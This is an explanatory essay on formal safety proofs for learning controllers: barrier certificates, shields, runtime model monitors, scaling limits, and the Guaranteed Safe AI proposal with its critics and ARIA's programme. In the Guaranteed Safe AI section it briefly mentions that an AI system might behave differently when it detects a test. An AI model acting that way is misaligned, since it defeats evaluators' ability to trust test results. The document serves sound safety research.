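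A quantity like this, whose expected next value is never above its current value, is called a supermartingale. The reasoning is the same as for the risk budget and the anytime-valid test. To prove that a system reaches its target with a failure probability of at most p, designers need a non-negative function V with these properties:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/p in every unsafe state.
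- Until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/p, the expected value of V falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

The last property also ensures that the system can't wander forever, because V can't keep falling without going below zero. If the aim is only to avoid unsafe states, not to reach a target, it is enough that the expected value of V never rises.

### Checking a neural network's behaviour

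A certificate for a particular policy has to hold in every state, including states never reached in testing. When the policy is a neural network, its designers therefore have to know what it might do across whole regions of the state space.

Reachability analysis begins with a box that contains every possible starting state. The software calculates a range that contains every action the policy network could choose from those states, and then a new box that contains every state the system could reach next. It repeats this for as many steps as the claim covers. If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that many steps.

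The boxes are usually larger than necessary. Suppose one part of a network calculates x, another calculates −x, and a third adds them. The sum is always zero, but if x can be anything from 0 to 1, a simple interval calculation puts −x between −1 and 0 and the sum between −1 and 1, because it treats x and −x as if they varied independently. Such errors can grow from step to step until a safe policy appears dangerous. Smaller boxes reduce these errors but take more computing time.

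Another approach, abstraction, divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a single state. The software works out which cells the policy could reach from each one, then runs the deletion algorithm on the resulting finite model. This method can prove the real system safe, but a failure in the model may only mean that the cells are too large.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use cells to check a supermartingale. They start with a policy from an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and train a second neural network to act as V. A separate program then checks the required properties in every cell. If a check fails, the program either divides the cell into smaller ones or returns it as a counterexample, and training continues.

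The program checks one point in each cell and adds a safety margin to cover the rest. The margin depends on the size of the cell and on how quickly V, the policy and the system's dynamics can change. This becomes a problem when the permitted failure probability is tiny, because V must then be steep. For a limit of one in a million, V has to rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones, which requires a large margin or very small cells.

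Badings and colleagues reduce the problem by working with the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In their numerical example, with a limit of one failure in 10,000, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. A system with two state variables then needs at least 3,600 times fewer cells. They also found a way to calculate tighter limits on how steep a neural network can be.

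These improvements made it possible to consistently verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Supporting that figure by testing would take about three million runs without a failure. The guarantee applies to the final policy, which may differ from the original because training adjusts both the policy and the certificate. Any later change to the policy requires a new check, so a certificate for one policy lacks the main advantage of a shield. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses the related problem of reusing parts of a certificate after the system changes.

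### How computing costs grow

The number of test runs needed to show that failures are rare doesn't depend on how many variables describe the system. A robot arm with twelve variables needs the same 3/ε runs as the walkway robot with one. The cost of a proof, however, can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If software divides each variable into 100 intervals and checks a million cells a second, the times are:

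| State variables | Cells | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | A hundredth of a second |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 4 | 10⁸ | Under 2 minutes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years |

A basic model of a drone needs only twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Halving the width of the cells would make a pass take 4,096 times as long. Dividing only the cells that need it, as Badings and colleagues do, can save a lot of computation but doesn't remove the exponential growth in the worst case.

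According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. That figure may refer to the environment before irrelevant details are removed, because they cite the same work for both the figure and the removal. Tempest, the tool that Pranger and Könighofer use, stores every state individually, which they say limits it to small state spaces. They plan to add methods that represent many states at once.

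For neural barriers, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* reports checking larger networks than the best methods based on general-purpose logic solvers could. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports outperforming earlier methods, particularly for systems with many variables.

Designers can often make the problem smaller by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. In the Pac-Man task, each coin is either present or collected, so every extra coin doubles the number of possible states. But the coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left them out of the safety model, so they could calculate a shield with only a little over 100,000 states.

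To reduce the work, RSS has the car calculate how much it may accelerate given each neighbour separately, then obey the strictest limit. With twenty neighbours, each described by a position and a speed, a joint grid with 100 intervals per variable would have 10⁸⁰ cells, while RSS needs only twenty calculations. This works because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that can't contradict each other. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, that rule could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the cars together.

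## What the proofs assume, and the data those assumptions need

The careful robot is safe on the walkway because a gust never pushes it more than one cell. If a gust could push it two cells, the deletion algorithm would remove every position, no matter how rare such gusts were.

But a robot can survive that wind for a very long time. Suppose it stays put in cell 1 and moves left from every other cell. A double gust carries it from cell 1 to cell 3, and each further double gust carries it one cell to the right. In each calm step, it moves back one cell. It therefore falls only after six double gusts in a row, or more than six if calm steps come between them. The table shows how long it lasts on average, at ten steps a second, if each step independently brings either a double gust or no wind.

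| Chance of a double gust at each step | Average time until a fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21 hours |
| 1% | 3,100 years |
| 0.1% | 3 billion years |

The robot fails worst-case analysis in all three rows. It will eventually fall in each case, but an owner who wants ten years of service would reject the robot in the first row and accept it in the second. The proof for the careful robot has the opposite weakness, because one double gust in cell 6 or 7 would throw that robot off.

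The table also assumes that gusts are independent. Six double gusts in a row last 0.6 seconds. If double gusts blow only during one hour-long storm a year, and blow continuously then, they occur in about 0.01% of steps. Going by the table, the robot would then last far longer than three billion years, but it would actually fall in the first second of the first storm.

### How much wind to record

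Anyone who relies on the one-cell limit needs evidence for it. If they record n steps of wind and see no double gust, they can be 95% confident only that double gusts occur in at most about 3/n of steps. Any policy inside the shield then has at least a (1 − 3/n)ᴴ chance of staying safe for H steps. To show that at most 1% of million-step missions fail, they would have to record about 300 million steps, or nearly a year of wind. Testing the robot itself would take about as long, because it would need 299 missions of a million steps each without a failure.

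The proof doesn't reduce the amount of data needed in this case, but wind records, unlike test runs, stay valid when the policy changes. Testing twenty versions of the policy separately would take 19 years, while one year of wind records covers them all. The developers can also collect the records before they build a robot, so collecting them doesn't risk a robot falling off the walkway.

A model can save far more data when a failure requires several rare events. For the robot that keeps to the left, we only need to show that double gusts occur in at most 1% of steps, which takes 299 steps, or thirty seconds of wind, without a double gust. A million-step mission then has only about a one in a million chance of a fall. Showing this by testing the robot would take three million missions, or 9,500 years.

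This enormous reduction in data comes from assuming that gusts are independent and never push the robot more than two cells. Thirty seconds of wind data is very weak evidence for either assumption. A seven-cell gust would immediately throw the robot off the walkway from cell 1. To keep that risk below one in a million per mission, such gusts would have to occur less than once in 10¹² steps, and showing that from wind records would again take 9,500 years. When a single event can cause a failure, ruling it out by observation takes as much data as testing the robot. The alternatives are to show that such a gust is physically impossible or to build a wall beside the walkway.

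### Checking the model while the robot runs

A robot can also compare the model with what actually happens. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, proposed this in 2018 for learning agents that control physical machines. One of their examples is a car on a straight road that can accelerate at a fixed rate or coast. Engineers first prove that the permitted actions are safe if the car obeys certain equations of motion. Software then derives two checks from the same model:

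- The controller monitor checks whether the proof covers an action.
- The model monitor checks whether the car has moved as the equations predict.

For example, a car that accelerates at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s should reach 20.3 m/s and travel 2.015 metres in a tenth of a second. As long as the observations match the model, the agent may choose only verified actions, and the proof applies during and after training.

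If the observations stop matching the model, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm allows the agent to try any action. Fulton and Platzer then reward the agent for returning to conditions that the model describes. In what they call preliminary experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe states, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

The monitor helps only if it detects the model's error before the error causes harm. If a double gust hits the robot in cell 1, the robot lands in cell 3, and the monitor detects the error while the robot is still five double gusts from a fall. If the same gust hits in cell 7, the robot falls just as the monitor detects the error. Designers who plan to rely on a monitor therefore need to keep the robot further from danger than the proof requires.

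*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models instead of one. Each has its own control program and safety proof, and engineers can create more by changing a model's equations and adapting its program and proof to match. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model. It discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it, and it can choose actions that are likely to eliminate models sooner. The agent stays safe if one of the models is accurate, because no observation will contradict that model.

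Suppose the designers know that gusts push the robot one cell but not in which direction. At first, the robot can't stay in cell 1 or cell 7. After the first gust to the right, it can discard the model with gusts to the left and stay in cell 1.

This method can't eliminate a model just because it allows events that never seem to happen. Calm weather is consistent with a model that allows double gusts, so the robot would have to keep choosing actions that are safe under that model forever. With double gusts possible, no action on the walkway is sure to keep the robot safe. Fulton and Platzer require at least one action that is safe under every remaining model, so the designers would have to exclude double gusts from the models and justify that with data or physics.

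### Shields based on estimated probabilities

The designers could keep double gusts in the model, estimate how often they occur and use a probabilistic shield, but the estimate may be wrong.

One solution is to assume the highest rate of double gusts consistent with the data. After 10,000 steps without a double gust, the 95% upper limit on their rate is 3 in 10,000, so the shield assumes that rate. The chance that this method sets the limit below the true rate is at most 5%. Vignola and colleagues use the same principle when they plan for a range of plausible dynamics. If the shield updates the limit as it collects more data, it needs a method that stays valid under repeated checks, such as a confidence sequence.

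A Bayesian shield instead weights every possible rate by how probable it is, given the data and a prior. If the designers initially consider all rates equally likely, the average rate after 10,000 steps without a double gust is about 1 in 10,000. Using only that average would underestimate the chance of six double gusts in a row. It gives 10⁻²⁴, while averaging over all the possible rates gives a chance about 720 times as high, because if double gusts are more common than expected, they are more common at all six steps.

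Both kinds of shield account only for events that the designers included in the model. If the model doesn't include seven-cell gusts, the shield will assign them a probability of zero no matter how much data it collects.

### Permanent safety when the probabilities are unknown

Wu and colleagues use sampled disturbances to estimate the chance of reaching an invariant set. Their method relies on a theorem that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains an invariant set.

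If there is an invariant set, a system that starts there never leaves. The other half of the proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose permanent safety is possible from at least one state. Find the states where its probability is highest, and call that probability m.
2. The probability from any state is the average of the probabilities from the states that could come next. An average can equal the maximum only if everything that contributes to it also equals the maximum. So from a state with probability m, the system moves with certainty to another state with probability m.
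3. If some disturbance could push the system out of this group of states, very similar disturbances would do so too. Together they would have a positive probability, which contradicts step 2. So no disturbance in the range can push the system out, and the group is an invariant set.

The proof assumes that the dynamics are continuous and that the safe set is bounded and includes its edges. It also assumes that disturbances are independent, come from one fixed distribution, and have some chance of falling near every point in the assumed range. If that range is wrong, the conclusion can change completely. The careful robot has a 100% chance of staying safe forever if gusts never move it more than one cell, but every robot's chance is zero if double gusts occur even once in a billion steps on average. As the impossibility theorems suggest, a finite wind record with no double gusts can't settle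 which case is true.

For a system that starts outside the invariant set, the guarantee is (1 − ε)ᴷ, where K is the most steps the system can need to reach the set. K depends on how fast the certificate's value grows. Suppose the certificate's largest value is 100 times its value at the start. Then K is 49 if the value grows by at least 10% at each step and 12 if it grows by at least 50%, though fewer starting states may meet the 50% requirement.

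With K = 50 and ε = 1%, the guarantee is only about 60%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.02%. With δ = 0.001 and m = 20 open parameters, the scenario bound then requires about 270,000 samples instead of 5,400. At ten samples a second, that is seven and a half hours of wind data. Reducing the permitted failure probability from 1% to one in a million would take 2.7 billion samples, or eight and a half years of data.

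Each sample also adds computing time. In one example with two state variables, 306 samples took 21 seconds and 1,528 took three minutes. If the time grew in proportion, 270,000 samples would take about nine hours.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a model of two interacting species, among other systems. The invariant set they computed covered 66% of the safe set, a worst-case certificate covered 80%, and the certificate based on samples covered 94%. In simulation, the growth condition held for more than 99.6% of disturbances from every state they tested, above the 97% that the guarantee required.

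The largest example had six state variables. The invariant set covered 6.5% of the safe set, but the system had at least an 80% chance of staying safe permanently from 19% of the safe set, and at least a 50% chance from 73% of it.

These improvements depend partly on the choice of disturbances. In the six-variable example, disturbances can range from −1 to 1, but their standard deviation is only 0.02. The worst-case method must therefore allow for disturbances fifty standard deviations from the average, which practically never occur. Wu and colleagues found that the certified regions were generally smaller when the disturbances were less concentrated around zero.

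Assuming a wider range makes the invariant set smaller and can eliminate it, as it does on the walkway. This limits how generous a range designers can assume when they are unsure of the true one.

### Defining the safe set for cameras and language models

So far, the shield has always had the robot's correct cell. A robot with a camera has to estimate its cell from images. If it mistakes cell 7 for cell 6, the shield will allow it to stay put, and a gust at that step will throw it off. With a 10% chance of a gust at each step and one such mistake in every 1,000 images, an idle robot in cell 7 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step. Showing that the camera system's error rate is below ε takes about 3/ε images with no errors, collected in the conditions where the robot will work.

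*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends defining safety for the whole system, because nobody can write a formula that identifies every image of a pedestrian. A rule about the distance between a car and a pedestrian refers to positions on the road, so it can be written without describing what a pedestrian looks like. But to prove that the car follows the rule, engineers still need to know how wrong the car's estimate of those positions can be.

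For an agent based on a language model, the requirement can be hard to state. A rule that the agent must never write to files outside one folder is easy to specify, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, is much harder. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what they do next. Designers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to determine what it believes.

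Designers can use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, but a capable system may satisfy the proxy and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification may have to be very accurate, particularly for a system that plans well. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits.

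### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of highly capable AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees like those society expects for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that tests alone can't provide such guarantees, because conditions change, attackers look for weaknesses that testers missed, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better engineering theory helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

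Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts, and they grade different versions of each by how much safety it would provide.

| Part | Purpose | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's actions | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model verified against the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A comprehensive formal definition |
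| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the model | Ad hoc tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

The walkway proof has the same structure. The limit on the wind is the world model, "always stay on the walkway" is the specification, and the deletion algorithm is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. They account for errors in the world model with the same calculation used for the wind records. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in it for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

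Experts can write a world model by hand for a machine in a controlled environment. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems write models that people can inspect, or using Bayesian methods to learn a range of plausible models from data. Exact Bayesian calculations are usually too slow, so the researchers hope approximations will improve with more computing power.

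They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to understand. They propose instead to specify a set of things a person might do and require the AI to be safe for all of them. This brings back the problem of worst-case reasoning. If other drivers might do anything physically possible, a car may have no safe way to join traffic. If the set is smaller, someone has to justify what it excludes.

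The proposal also includes monitors that check the world model during operation. Its design for a self-driving car has a backup system with a more limited safety requirement and weaker assumptions about the road. If conditions fall outside the range the main model covers, the car switches to the backup, ideally before anything goes wrong.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that no model of the world can be accurate enough. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Finally, if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world well enough for those plans to work.

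That last argument seems weak, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan well enough for that plan to succeed, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. Explicit assumptions are an advantage because other people can check them, but they can still be wrong.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software in the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but this couldn't rule out a broken transistor or guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would reduce a 50% chance of failure to about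 40%.

Dickson expects the most serious AI threats to be much harder to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a model would have to simulate the virus's effects on an entire body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A whole-body model would also need detailed data. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up about a million times as much.

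A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this unfair to the proposal, which includes much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That proof could rely on comparing each order with the list, without simulating a body. But it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, and the proposal, in a passage Dickson quotes, also aims to limit the risk of harmful uses more generally. His objection applies much less to the narrow goal than to this broader one.

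In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes two main objections. First, even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Second, developers who use a world model still have to show that it matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

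The first objection matters less if the verifier checks only what the AI proposes to do. A shield on the walkway works this way, without any information about the policy's internal calculations. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow this, even for an AI that nobody can interpret. The second objection is harder to answer. On the walkway, moving the problem to the wind helped because wind data stay valid for every policy. Data about how people respond to an AI may not stay valid, because a new version can persuade or provoke them in ways the old one didn't.

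Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific points but argued that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, instead of verifying whatever already exists. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof that it meets a specification. A simple, trusted program would then check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Omohundro expected AI systems to make such proofs fast and cheap to produce.

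Easier proofs would help with the verifier, but they wouldn't show that the world model is accurate or that the specification is complete. Another commenter in the same discussion gives the example of a program that sends a series of seemingly harmless requests to someone else's database and triggers an unknown bug. Engineers can prove that the program does what its specification allows, but to prove that it harms no other system, they would have to describe every way other systems can go wrong.

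### A programme that changed direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple originally led. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the first version of its plan, published in early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical areas. One part of the programme would build mathematical tools for models and proofs. The second, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, would be an £18 million award to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. A third would apply the resulting "gatekeeper AI" to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

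In late 2025, ARIA dropped its original plans for the machine-learning part and expanded the work on mathematical tools. In 2026, with Ammann as programme director, it moved the main focus of the applications to cybersecurity, and it also mentions microelectronics as a likely early area. In an interview about the change, ARIA (2025) said that the programme needed results sooner because AI might transform society sooner than expected, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. It also cited an earlier US programme that had shown formal verification could make software meaningfully more secure.

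The new focus suits formal methods. A program's possible states and instructions are part of its design, so engineers don't have to infer them from observations as they do with wind. They can also state many security requirements exactly, such as that nobody can log in without the correct credentials. But software runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.
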